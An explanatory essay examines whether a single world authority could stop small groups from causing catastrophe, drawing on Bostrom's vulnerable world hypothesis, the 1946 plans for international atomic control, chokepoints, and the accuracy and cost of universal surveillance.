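# Can a single world authority stop small groups from causing catastrophe?

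## What a singleton is, and the problem of small groups with great destructive power

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the term from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member, and uses it to cover world governments, world dictatorships, ruling machines and some less familiar arrangements. The idea matters to the study of catastrophic risk because separate states may be unable to contain certain dangers. For example, biotechnology or a future invention might let a handful of people cause destruction on a scale that has so far required a great power. A single world authority might prevent this, but it might also fail or turn out to be worse than what it prevents.

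### Bostrom's definition

According to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. "Any threat" cannot be quite literal, because, as the blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (Technically Exists, 2018) objects, no agency could survive the end of the universe. The objection is much weaker if the agency need only prevent threats that other agents could bring about, which are the ones that matter here.

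A democratic world republic or a dictatorship could hold these powers. So could a superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, if nobody else was strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. A singleton could also exist without a ruler. Bostrom imagines a moral code whose followers give each other preferential treatment. Once enough people follow the code and can monitor and enforce compliance, the holdouts do better by joining, and it spreads to everyone. He counts the code as a singleton too if it is detailed enough to coordinate action across the whole world.

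The concept is therefore much broader than world government, which is one type of singleton among many. An Earth government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A singleton need not resemble a large bureaucracy. It could leave its inhabitants to pursue their own goals, as a liberal state does, or enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that they hardly noticed it. According to Bostrom, all forms of singleton can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. They need not be benevolent, and LessWrong's wiki entry *Singleton* includes the case of one that obliterates civilization on coming to power.

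### What the definition leaves open

By definition, a singleton can defeat any threat to itself, but it may not be able to stop a terrorist from killing the people it governs. An engineered disease could kill hundreds of millions of people and leave the world government with its staff, a loyal police force and no rivals. A government that failed to prevent the disease would still be a singleton. The definition also includes control over the major features of a domain, but a few people in a rented laboratory are not a major feature before their attack succeeds, so a singleton could have that control and still fail to stop them.

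In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom observes that even highly functional states try to prevent murder but do not fully succeed. He describes this as a degree of anarchy "at the bottom", in addition to the more familiar anarchy among states. It hardly weakens these states' supremacy at home.

An authority that is to stop small groups must therefore meet three requirements that go beyond being a singleton:

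- It must detect the attempt while there is still time to act.
- It must be able and willing to stop it. An agency might have the means and still judge the intrusion too costly, or care little about deaths that leave its rule intact.
- It must not be the source of the danger itself, whether through its rulers or through employees with access to the weapons.

The last requirement matters because the small group may be insiders, as nuclear history suggests. It is easy to neglect because people tend to picture outsiders. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, for the claim that the United States delegated launch authority several levels down the chain of command for a significant part of the Cold War. Even more officers were physically able to launch, with or without authority. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point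 held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases. If the rulers of a singleton abuse their power, no other state remains to restrain them.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The case for worrying about small groups rests largely on an argument about technology. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and humanity cannot put a ball back.

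His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. Stated more exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts more than a decade. The first of these is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza, as a share of world population. The semi-anarchic default condition is today's world order, and it has three features:

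- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a gravely illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate on the gravest matters when their vital security interests pull the other way.
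- Diverse motives. The world holds a great many actors with the usual human spread of aims. Many are self-interested, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom names these few the apocalyptic residual.

To show what a black ball might look like, he rewrites the history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb from that idea required several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. He imagines that a sheet or two of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough instead. Szilard could not have kept the secret, because warning his colleagues would have meant telling them, and others would have found it anyway. A government ban on nuclear physics would have led dismissed physicists to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have carried on.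 In the optimistic version, after the first cities burned, states might have confiscated glass and batteries and enforced the ban with informants, raids and summary executions. In the pessimistic version, order collapses into civil wars fought with nuclear weapons, until nobody can assemble a bomb any longer.

This "easy nukes" story is a thought experiment and gives no evidence that such a technology exists. It does show that a fact of physics, which nobody chose, protected the world in the actual case. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000 if bought as electricity at about five cents a kilowatt-hour, which makes the escape look narrower. The obstacle was fissile material, which states can guard, rather than energy.

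Bostrom calls a technology like "easy nukes" a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning that it is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes, most cities would probably survive and the case might not qualify. If the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, the case would qualify, and Bostrom expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years. If an average person could make a bomb that destroys a city, no individual would devastate civilization alone, but hundreds of people acting separately would.

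His other types do not depend on small groups. In a Type-2a vulnerability ("safe first strike"), powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have strong incentives to do so. In Type-2b ("worse global warming"), a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the combined damage is devastating. In Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"), a technology carries a hidden risk and causes devastation by accident, as in an imagined physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter.

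Small groups are harder for a world authority to control than states are. The states in a "safe first strike" are few and conspicuous. Most of them want to survive, so threats work on them, and a singleton would, almost by definition, have the power to order their arsenals dismantled and send inspectors. Type-1 attackers may be anyone with the right training, and punishment does not deter the ones who matter. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from such an attack. In a population of eight billion, that means more than 8,000 people, though few of them would have the skill for anything difficult. As evidence that such people exist, he cites the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons.

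Making people less murderous on average would not help much either. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The effect is small because the number of willing attackers a future technology would require is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and some technologies would require only one.

Bostrom concludes that only extremely effective preventive policing, which he illustrates with continuous surveillance of everyone, offers general protection against Type-1 vulnerabilities. This does not strictly require a singleton, since each state could police its own territory. But some states might refuse, perhaps out of respect for privacy, and a single refusal could be enough to let a pandemic start. A world authority would therefore be needed to compel those states, and the policing would still have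 to work.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but holds that nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. Nielsen proposes a contrasting "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its extinction nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. A world could be friendly in Nielsen's sense and vulnerable in Bostrom's, because extinction is a much higher threshold than the death of 15 per cent of the population.

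Nielsen thinks one argument for the friendly view is weak. The argument is that if a simple recipe for ruin existed, nature or accident would have produced it by now. But chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, even over billions of years, whereas someone who understands matter can search on purpose. He also notes that whether such a recipe exists depends on more than the laws of physics. For example, whether a given molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on which antibodies existing immune systems can make. A world that is vulnerable now could therefore become less so with better defences.

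### The arithmetic of many independent actors

The worry about numbers has a simple mathematical core. Suppose that N people are each able to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a chance p of doing so in a given year, independently of the rest. One person refrains with probability 1 − p. All of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one acts is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

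Suppose each of 100 people independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 63 per cent. If each person's chance stays fixed at any level above zero, a catastrophe becomes almost certain as the number of people grows.

The physician John Sotos applied the same reasoning to the lifespan of civilizations in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). The chance of survival over y years is (1 − p)^(Ny), and for small p the median survival time is about 0.7/(Np) years. For nuclear weapons he sets N at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biotechnology he counted about 180,000 people who had written five or more scientific articles indexed under "genetic techniques" from 2008 to 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*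 (2021) puts that count into Sotos's equation with a chance of one in a million per person per year, and gets a median survival time of 3.8 years.

The model's results depend on uncertain inputs and are not a forecast. The 180,000 are people who might be able to exploit a civilization-ending genetic technique if someone discovered one, and Sotos grants that far fewer engineer organisms. Nobody has measured p, and the model assumes that every attack succeeds. The relation between the number of capable people and survival time is more reliable than the estimates themselves. At the same p, going from two capable people to 180,000 shortens the median survival time 90,000-fold.

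The small example also assumes that the 100 people act independently. If they all responded to the same trigger, and acted together or not at all, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 per cent instead of 63 per cent. Imitation matters more when devastation takes many separate attacks, as with "easy nukes", where Bostrom expects the first attack to give others the idea.

The equation also gives a rough measure of how effective an authority would have to be. For a median survival time of 1,000 years, Sotos calculates that Np must be no more than 0.0007. With 180,000 people and a probability of one in a million for each, Np is 0.18. An authority that intercepted attempts would therefore have to stop at least 99.6 per cent of them, letting through no more than about one in 260. Stopping nine in ten would raise the median survival time from about four years to under forty. Sotos leaves open whether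 anything short of pervasive and perfect surveillance could bring the risk to zero.

An average risk per actor can hide one very dangerous actor. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* gives a median of 251 years for 2,755 actors who each have a one-in-a-million annual chance of using the weapon, but if just one of them has a 15 per cent chance, the median falls to 4.2 years. An authority that has reached its 99.6 per cent faces the same problem. If its policing does not cover one of its own officials, and that official has a 15 per cent annual chance of using the weapon, the median would fall from 1,000 years to about four.

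## The 1946 plan for international ownership of atomic energy

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make material for atomic bombs. This was the first serious attempt to put a destructive technology under one world authority. The planners feared surprise attack by states and wrote little about small groups. But they chose to control a scarce material that a terrorist group needs as much as a government does to build a bomb.

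### Why inspection alone would fail

The plan began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, which appointed five consultants in January 1946. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired them. The others were Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three senior industry executives. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. It started from the idea most people then had in mind, that nations would promise not to make atomic weapons and international inspectors would check that they kept the promise.

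The five rejected this unanimously, mainly because the work leading to a power station and the work leading to a bomb are largely the same. A nation could lawfully mine uranium, build reactors and stockpile plutonium, and break its promise only at the end. Until then, inspectors would see permitted activities and have to try to judge what the operators intended.

The job would also be enormous and unpleasant. One estimate was that a single diffusion plant, a factory that separates the explosive form of uranium from the ordinary form, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Barnard and colleagues doubted that able engineers would want a career of auditing and looking for bad faith. Yet only able engineers could do the work, since inspectors can't search intelligently for a factory that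 runs on a principle they don't know. An inspectorate that did no research of its own would soon know less than the people it was watching.

The 1946 plan gave most weight to rivalry between nations. A nation that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to start its own secret programme, and the neighbour could reason the same way. More inspectors would not remove this suspicion while each nation held plants it could convert to making weapons.

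### Owning the mines and the plants

The consultants based their solution on physics and geology. Uranium is the only natural substance of any abundance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield a nuclear explosive, but only with a fairly substantial amount of uranium to start the process. Both elements occur in high concentrations only under special geological conditions, so the places to watch were limited. Barnard and colleagues wrote that protection would have been "vastly more difficult" if atomic energy could have come from clay or iron.

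The 1946 plan called for an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, mine them, and run the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. The Y-12 National Security Complex, the American weapons plant at Oak Ridge, credits Oppenheimer with the idea of controlling atomic energy through the mines.

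Ownership would make violations much easier to recognise. An inspector who finds a uranium mine learns almost nothing if nations may mine for peaceful purposes, but if only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, whatever its owners say it is for. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". They admitted that a determined cheat might hide a single site, but they thought a whole programme, from mine to bomb, involved too many large and unusual undertakings to stay hidden. They therefore planned large-scale inspection only for raw materials. If the Authority suspected a place it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the nation concerned to grant access.

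The Authority would also do research, including on atomic explosives, so that its staff would be the first to know of any new way to make a bomb. Inspection would be a by-product of useful work, and an engineer who visited a national reactor to give technical advice would notice more than a policeman could.

Nations and private firms would keep everything else, under licence. The consultants classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or enriched uranium in quantity, and turning these into a weapon. Radioactive tracers for medicine and science were plainly safe, and so were small research reactors.

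Power reactors fell near the line between safe and dangerous activities. The Authority would lease "denatured" fuel for them, mixed with a material that made it unsuitable for explosives but still usable as fuel. If a nation diverted the fuel from one such reactor, the consultants expected it to need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. The Authority would have to make the fuel in dangerous plants that also produced power, so about half of all atomic power would remain an international monopoly. The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous to move as knowledge grew.

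A government might still seize one of the Authority's plants on its own soil. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* did not expect the Authority to be able to defend its property against the host nation, and considered any United Nations guard little more than a token. The plan was instead to spread the plants and stockpiles among nations in a strategic balance, so that if one nation seized those within its reach, others would have similar facilities within their own borders. The seizure would warn other nations, and according to the report, the aggressor would then need a year or more to produce enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war.

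The authority would have held a monopoly over one technology, and only for as long as the great powers found it worth protecting. Because it could not have defended its own plants, it would not have been a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The consultants did not want a stronger body and wished to limit it to the activities that safety required, because too much central authority might make "the price of security seem too high".

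### Baruch's changes and the Soviet answer

Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented a revised version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority and most of its functions but allowed "managerial control" as an alternative to ownership. He also warned that the public seemed to overestimate denaturing as a safety measure.

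Baruch's main addition was a demand that the treaty fix penalties in advance for illegally possessing or using a bomb, possessing or separating bomb material, seizing the Authority's plants, wilfully interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without its licence. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a penalty. Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a nation that broke this agreement, because a nation that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, and a long debate would use up the time available to stop it.

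This would have moved the arrangement closer to a singleton, at least formally. But Baruch did not specify the penalties or whose forces would impose them. Enforcing them against the Soviet Union or the United States could easily have led to a world war.

He also proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were operating and the punishments were in place. Until then it would hand over information and authority in stages. Acheson's committee had estimated that even the facts needed early on, for the negotiations, might save a well-equipped nation as much as one year of a five-year bomb programme.

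The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered on 19 June with *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946), which reversed the order of steps in the American plan. According to a press report, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (National Library of New Zealand), nations would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months, and pass laws with severe penalties within six. Each government would punish violators inside its own borders, a point Gromyko repeated in July (*Soviet's Proposal*, Papers Past). The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied with a history of weapons bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells. The more general objection, recorded in a telegram of 19 December 1946 in the Wilson Center archive, was that a ban was an essential part of any control system but could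 not by itself ensure peaceful use or protect the nations that kept to it.

On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American plan outright. *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (Nuremberg.media, 2021) sympathetically recounts the Soviet complaint that the Authority would be outside the Security Council's control and would decide by majority vote, when the United States could count on the majority. The complaint had merit, because the Soviet Union had few allies in the United Nations in 1946 and the Authority would have decided where to put plants and whom to accuse.

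Each side's timetable left the other exposed. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs, its only advantage, within three months, with no way to learn whether a Soviet programme existed. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to admit foreign geologists and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs.

At the end of December the Commission approved a report based largely on the American proposal by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet government was unwilling to give up its veto, and said it abstained because the proposal did not prohibit the bomb. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could still veto it, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

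### Whether Moscow could have agreed

In his memoir *Present at the Creation* (1969), Acheson blamed Baruch, arguing that the language of swift and sure punishment added nothing useful to a treaty and was almost certain to prevent Soviet acceptance. On this view, the Soviets might have accepted the milder March version if Baruch had not changed it.

Several historians doubt that the two sides ever had much chance of agreeing. Barton Bernstein, in *The Quest for Security* (1974), concluded that neither the American nor the Soviet government would take the risks that the other demanded. David Holloway argued in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans offered. Soviet documents published since then fit this view fairly well. The introduction to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* says that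 Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

The pessimists seem to have the better case, because even without the clause on punishment, the plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop work on a weapon that its rival had already used. Baruch's demand probably made refusal easier to defend in public, but it is much harder to show that the demand changed the outcome.

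### The argument for a world government

Some people thought the American plan did not go far enough. In *Atomic War or Peace* (1945), Albert Einstein called for a world government with power over all military matters, founded by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. The philosopher Bertrand Russell also argued that wars would continue until one authority held all the serious weapons. For a time he wanted the Western powers to press the Soviet Union to join, even at the risk of war. Both men reasoned that if the problem was rivalry between armed states, it made little sense to remove one weapon and leave the rivalry in place.

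Einstein admitted that he feared the tyranny of a world government, but said he feared another war more. Four leading Soviet scientists replied in a 1947 open letter that a world government would be a cover for the supremacy of the capitalist powers. This was official Soviet doctrine, but people of any politics could worry that a world government would serve whoever controlled it. Bostrom argues more generally that a world government is a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology or a special interest group captured it, the regime might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

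The Atomic Development Authority would have carried less of this risk because states would have kept all their weapons except atomic ones. For the same reason, it could not have forced a great power to join or obey.

### How a chokepoint stops small groups

The 1946 plan depends on what is now called a chokepoint, meaning a scarce material, machine or facility that a dangerous technology requires. Whoever controls the chokepoint controls the technology. Unlike punishment, this control can stop small groups whatever their motives. Someone in the apocalyptic residual may be willing to die for the chance to destroy a city, but he cannot build the bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

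A small group probably can't produce this material itself, so it would have to steal it, buy it, or get it from an insider. The authority can therefore concentrate on the stocks and the people who handle them, without needing to know what everyone else does at home.

The 1946 warning system fits this threat less well. The consultants expected large, visible events, such as a new mine or the seizure of a plant, to give warning, and a state would then need a year or more to build an arsenal. Baruch remarked that presumably no nation would start a war with only one bomb, but a terrorist group might be satisfied with one. The theft of a few kilograms could also go unnoticed for some time, particularly if a member of the Authority's own staff had falsified the accounts. The consultants' advice to keep stocks small, and to store them diluted or denatured, would have helped, because a thief would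 have had to take more material and process it afterwards. International ownership alone would not have solved the problem of insiders.

### The record since 1946

The world adopted something close to what the consultants had rejected. Nations own their mines, reactors and enrichment plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected many of them since 1957, and most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

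The results against states are mixed. Some of the failures happened as the consultants had predicted. India made its first nuclear explosive, tested in 1974, with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Under the 1946 plan, the Authority would have owned any reactor that made so much plutonium. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret enrichment programme. Iraq was a member of the treaty, and inspectors had been visiting its declared sites for years. Still, the consultants had called the chances "hopeless" if nations kept the dangerous activities in their own hands, and the result has been better than that. Bostrom counted nine nuclear-armed states in 2019, more than seventy years after the plan, and there has been no nuclear attack since Nagasaki.

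The record on small groups looks better still. Bostrom knows of no non-state actor that has possessed a nuclear weapon, although at least two have sought one. The scarcity of fissile material is probably much of the reason.

This record is weak evidence for a world authority, however, because no such authority existed and each government guarded its own stock. If anything, the record suggests that a chokepoint can keep a weapon from small groups without a world authority, as long as every government that holds the material guards it well. A world authority might guard the material better than the most careless governments do, but it would also put the whole stock under one organisation, whose mistakes would affect all of it.

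The record also does not prove that the risk is small. Suppose that the chance of a small group acquiring a bomb had been 3.6 per cent in every year since 1945. The chance of seeing no case in 81 years would still have been about 5 per cent, so the record does not firmly exclude a rate that high. Over a century, that rate would make at least one case about 97 per cent likely, though the true rate may be far lower. The record also does not reveal how much of the absence of cases is due to guards and inspections, to the difficulty of building a bomb, or to a shortage of competent people who wanted to try.

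### When the chokepoint disappears

A chokepoint can weaken even if the material stays scarce. Barnard and colleagues noticed that the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge were huge and used enormous amounts of power, but that this was "not a law of nature". Gas centrifuges have since enriched uranium with a small fraction of the electricity, in buildings that are much easier to hide. Uranium is still necessary, but enrichment plants have become a less reliable warning sign.

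The method fails if the ingredients are common. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, almost every household owns them, so finding them in someone's kitchen wouldn't help the police identify a bomb-maker. The consultants expected that a working Authority could add newly dangerous materials to its list fairly easily, but that assumes people can do without those materials in everyday life.

Pathogens pose a different problem from uranium because they multiply. An authority guarding uranium can tolerate small losses, but a few stolen cells or virus particles can be grown into a large amount.

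Governments can sometimes create a chokepoint where none exists naturally. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should supply synthetic DNA as a service, so that nobody needs their own synthesis machine. Others have proposed similar controls on the chips used to train AI systems. Bostrom warns that such targeted measures cover only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only for a time. For the rest, an authority would have to judge what people intend to do with things they are legally allowed to own. The 1946 consultants concluded that no inspectorate could do that reliably, even for a few hundred factories.

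## Bostrom's proposal to watch everyone all the time

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines applying the kind of inspection that the 1946 consultants had rejected to everyone on Earth at all times, with machines doing most of the monitoring. He offers this as an example of what general protection against small groups might require. The system would need extraordinarily low error rates and operators who did not abuse it.

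### Why lesser measures leave gaps

Bostrom arrives at surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. Suppose someone discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction, word of it spreads, and the ingredients are already in every town. A government could try several other measures before watching everyone.

It could try to keep the discovery secret, but this fails in the "easy nukes" story. Bostrom doubts that real scientists would keep quiet either, because if a cautious journal rejects a paper, its author can send it to a laxer one or post it online. If a hundred people know the secret and each decides separately whether publishing would do more good than harm, the one most optimistic about publishing decides for all of them. Bostrom and two colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse".

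Restricting access to materials fails when the ingredients are common. Punishment does not deter what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Asking laboratories to be more careful does not stop someone who wants to do harm.

Changing people's motives would not help much. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of willing attackers would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, and a short calculation supports this. He treats each order of magnitude in the number of attackers required as about equally likely. Halving the number available lowers it by only log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans four orders of magnitude, halving prevents devastation in about 0.3/4, or 7.5 per cent, of cases. Screening people for bad motives could achieve more in the first few years, when only specialists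 in certain laboratories can use the technology.

Halting all invention would prevent new dangers, but Bostrom regards permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. He favours differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, physicists could avoid research on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, which might make enrichment cheaper and easier to hide. This approach helps if a defence exists and arrives in time, but some weapons may never have a good defence.

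Eliminating the alternatives one by one shows that no single measure covers every case, but not that several together would fail against a technology that is likely to appear. A weapon could defeat them all only if it were easy to rediscover, simple to make from common goods and hard to defend against. Nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible. Bostrom himself thinks it may be prudent to start with partial measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and better tracking of key equipment.

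### The High-tech Panopticon

In the 18th century Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the panopticon, in which one guard could watch any cell and prisoners could not tell when they were being watched. Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" extends the idea to the whole population.

Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex staffed day and night.

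There a "freedom officer" watches, listens and chooses a response. The mildest is to ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view. The officer can also send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. In the few cases where the wearer ignores repeated warnings, the police may make an arrest.

People may take the tag off only where other sensors can observe them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. Other software and human overseers monitor everything the officers do, to prevent abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of all the ways someone could use such a system.

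Encryption would not protect a plotter, because the cameras would see his keyboard and screen. According to Bostrom, the system's success would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from permitted behaviour. Preparations for a biological attack may not look different enough. Someone who grows a virus to release it makes much the same movements as someone who grows it to test a vaccine, and a camera can't see which virus is in the tube. The authority would have to learn that from laboratory records or DNA suppliers, so universal surveillance would still depend partly on chokepoints.

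He also mentions narrower schemes, such as tagging only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern". A government might bar people under weak suspicion from using dangerous equipment, or lock up anyone who, on unreliable evidence, seemed more than 1 per cent likely to attempt to destroy a city. If each prisoner's likelihood were exactly 1 per cent, there would be 99 innocent prisoners for each plotter. Bostrom expects that in the "easy nukes" story, after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter.

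### How accurate the system would have to be

At one person in a million, the apocalyptic residual would number 8,000. Suppose that all of them have the means and each makes one attempt. If the system misses a share m of attempts, independently of one another, the chance that none succeeds is

(1 − m)^8000

| Share of attempts missed | Expected successful attacks | Chance that none succeeds |
|---|---|---|
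| 1 per cent | 80 | practically nil |
| 0.1 per cent | 8 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.8 | 45 per cent |
| 0.0013 per cent | 0.1 | 90 per cent |

A police force that stopped 99.9 per cent of murders would be extraordinarily effective, but surveillance with the same success rate against 8,000 attempted attacks would let eight through. If a single success ends civilization, a 90 per cent chance of surviving one round of attempts requires missing no more than about 1.3 in 100,000. If a fresh 8,000 people tried every year, the chance of surviving a decade at that miss rate would be about 35 per cent.

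This is much stricter than the 99.6 per cent interception rate that followed from Sotos's equation, because that calculation expected only 0.18 attempts a year. How destructive each attack is matters just as much. If each success killed a million people, as a bomb in a large city might, the system could miss 15 per cent of the 8,000 attempts before the deaths reached Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity. The economy would probably collapse well before that. Still, "easy nukes" would require very good policing, but not the nearly perfect policing needed against a pathogen that has to be released only once.

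The miss rate includes every plot that succeeds because the software overlooks it, the officer dismisses the alarm, or the police arrive too late. If these failures are equally common, each can happen in only about four plots per million.

The authority could miss fewer plotters by making the software more sensitive, but that would produce more false alarms. If the system wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people, it produces 8 million false alarms, or about 1,000 for every plotter. This is ten times the ratio of innocent people to plotters that Bostrom thinks a frightened public would accept. The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because his ratio concerned imprisonment, and a short conversation might settle most false alarms. But to reach Bostrom's ratio, officers would have to clear at least nine in ten of the innocent people flagged while still recognising almost every real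 plotter.

The error rate also matters. If the system flags 0.1 per cent of people each day, the average person would be wrongly flagged about every three years. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them would take about 170,000 officers a day on eight-hour shifts. That many officers would be affordable, but it is harder to believe that they would stay alert enough to miss only a few plotters in a million.

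In a footnote, Bostrom suggests using ordinary citizens instead. The system would send an anonymised feed to a hundred people chosen at random, and if at least ten of them thought it needed investigation, the authorities would receive the full version. If each viewer has a 30 per cent chance of recognising a real plot and a 5 per cent chance of voting to investigate an innocent person, and the viewers err independently, the panel misses only about four plots in ten million and passes on about 3 per cent of the false alarms, or 28 for each plotter. But people who know nothing about microbiology will tend to overlook the same things, so their errors won't be independent. At 8 million alarms a day, everyone in the world would also have to serve on a panel about once every ten days.

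### Why one refusing country matters

Each state could build a Panopticon for its own citizens, but a pandemic could start in any state that didn't, so Bostrom adds global governance to his proposal. He compares a state that refused, even if otherwise well governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, but says it would impose a far larger risk on everyone else.

Under the same assumptions, even small exceptions would be dangerous. If one country of a million people did no preventive policing, while every other country caught every plotter, there would be one expected attacker and the world's chance of survival would fall to 37 per cent. If the country had ten million people, the chance would be about 1 in 22,000. To keep a 90 per cent chance, the whole world could leave only about 105,000 people unwatched. Plotters could also move to the unwatched country, which would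 lower the chance further.

In Bostrom's argument, either a world government or a single superpower could compel the refusing state, provided the superpower were dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency. He adds that the necessary capacity need not rely only on fully legitimate means. A superpower that could do this would be a singleton or close to one.

The limit of 105,000 also applies to the authority's own staff. The 170,000 officers on duty would alone exceed it if they were exempt, so they would have to wear tags too, as would their supervisors, the rulers and the engineers who maintain the software. Bostrom provides for monitoring the officers but does not explain who could order the rulers' arrest.

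### What it would cost

Bostrom writes that continuous monitoring of the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year. The $140 illustrates what would be affordable and is not an estimate of the system's actual cost.

For 8 billion people the cost would be $1.12 trillion, which is under 1 per cent of world output only if output exceeds $112 trillion. In 2019, with about 7.7 billion people, the cost would have been $1.08 trillion. World output that year was roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates, so the share was about 1.2 per cent. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, output was roughly $135 trillion and the share about 0.8 per cent. Bostrom's claim was therefore correct only at purchasing power parity when he made it. Output at market rates has since grown enough to make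 the claim about right on either measure.

Purchasing power parity is better suited to the wages of local officers than to cameras and chips, which cost about the same everywhere. In the poorest countries, output per person is only a few hundred dollars a year at market rates, so $140 would be a very heavy expense and richer countries would have to pay.

Bostrom thinks that at this price the system would probably save money overall, since it could nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on courts and prisons. This creates a difficulty for his case, because the savings depend on using the cameras to enforce ordinary laws, including ones that many people oppose. His argument from catastrophic risk supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. A government that had bought the system to prevent catastrophes would have a financial reason to use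 it for ordinary law enforcement as well.

### What Bostrom concludes

Bostrom calls his argument a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He does not say whether, all things considered, the world should build such a system.

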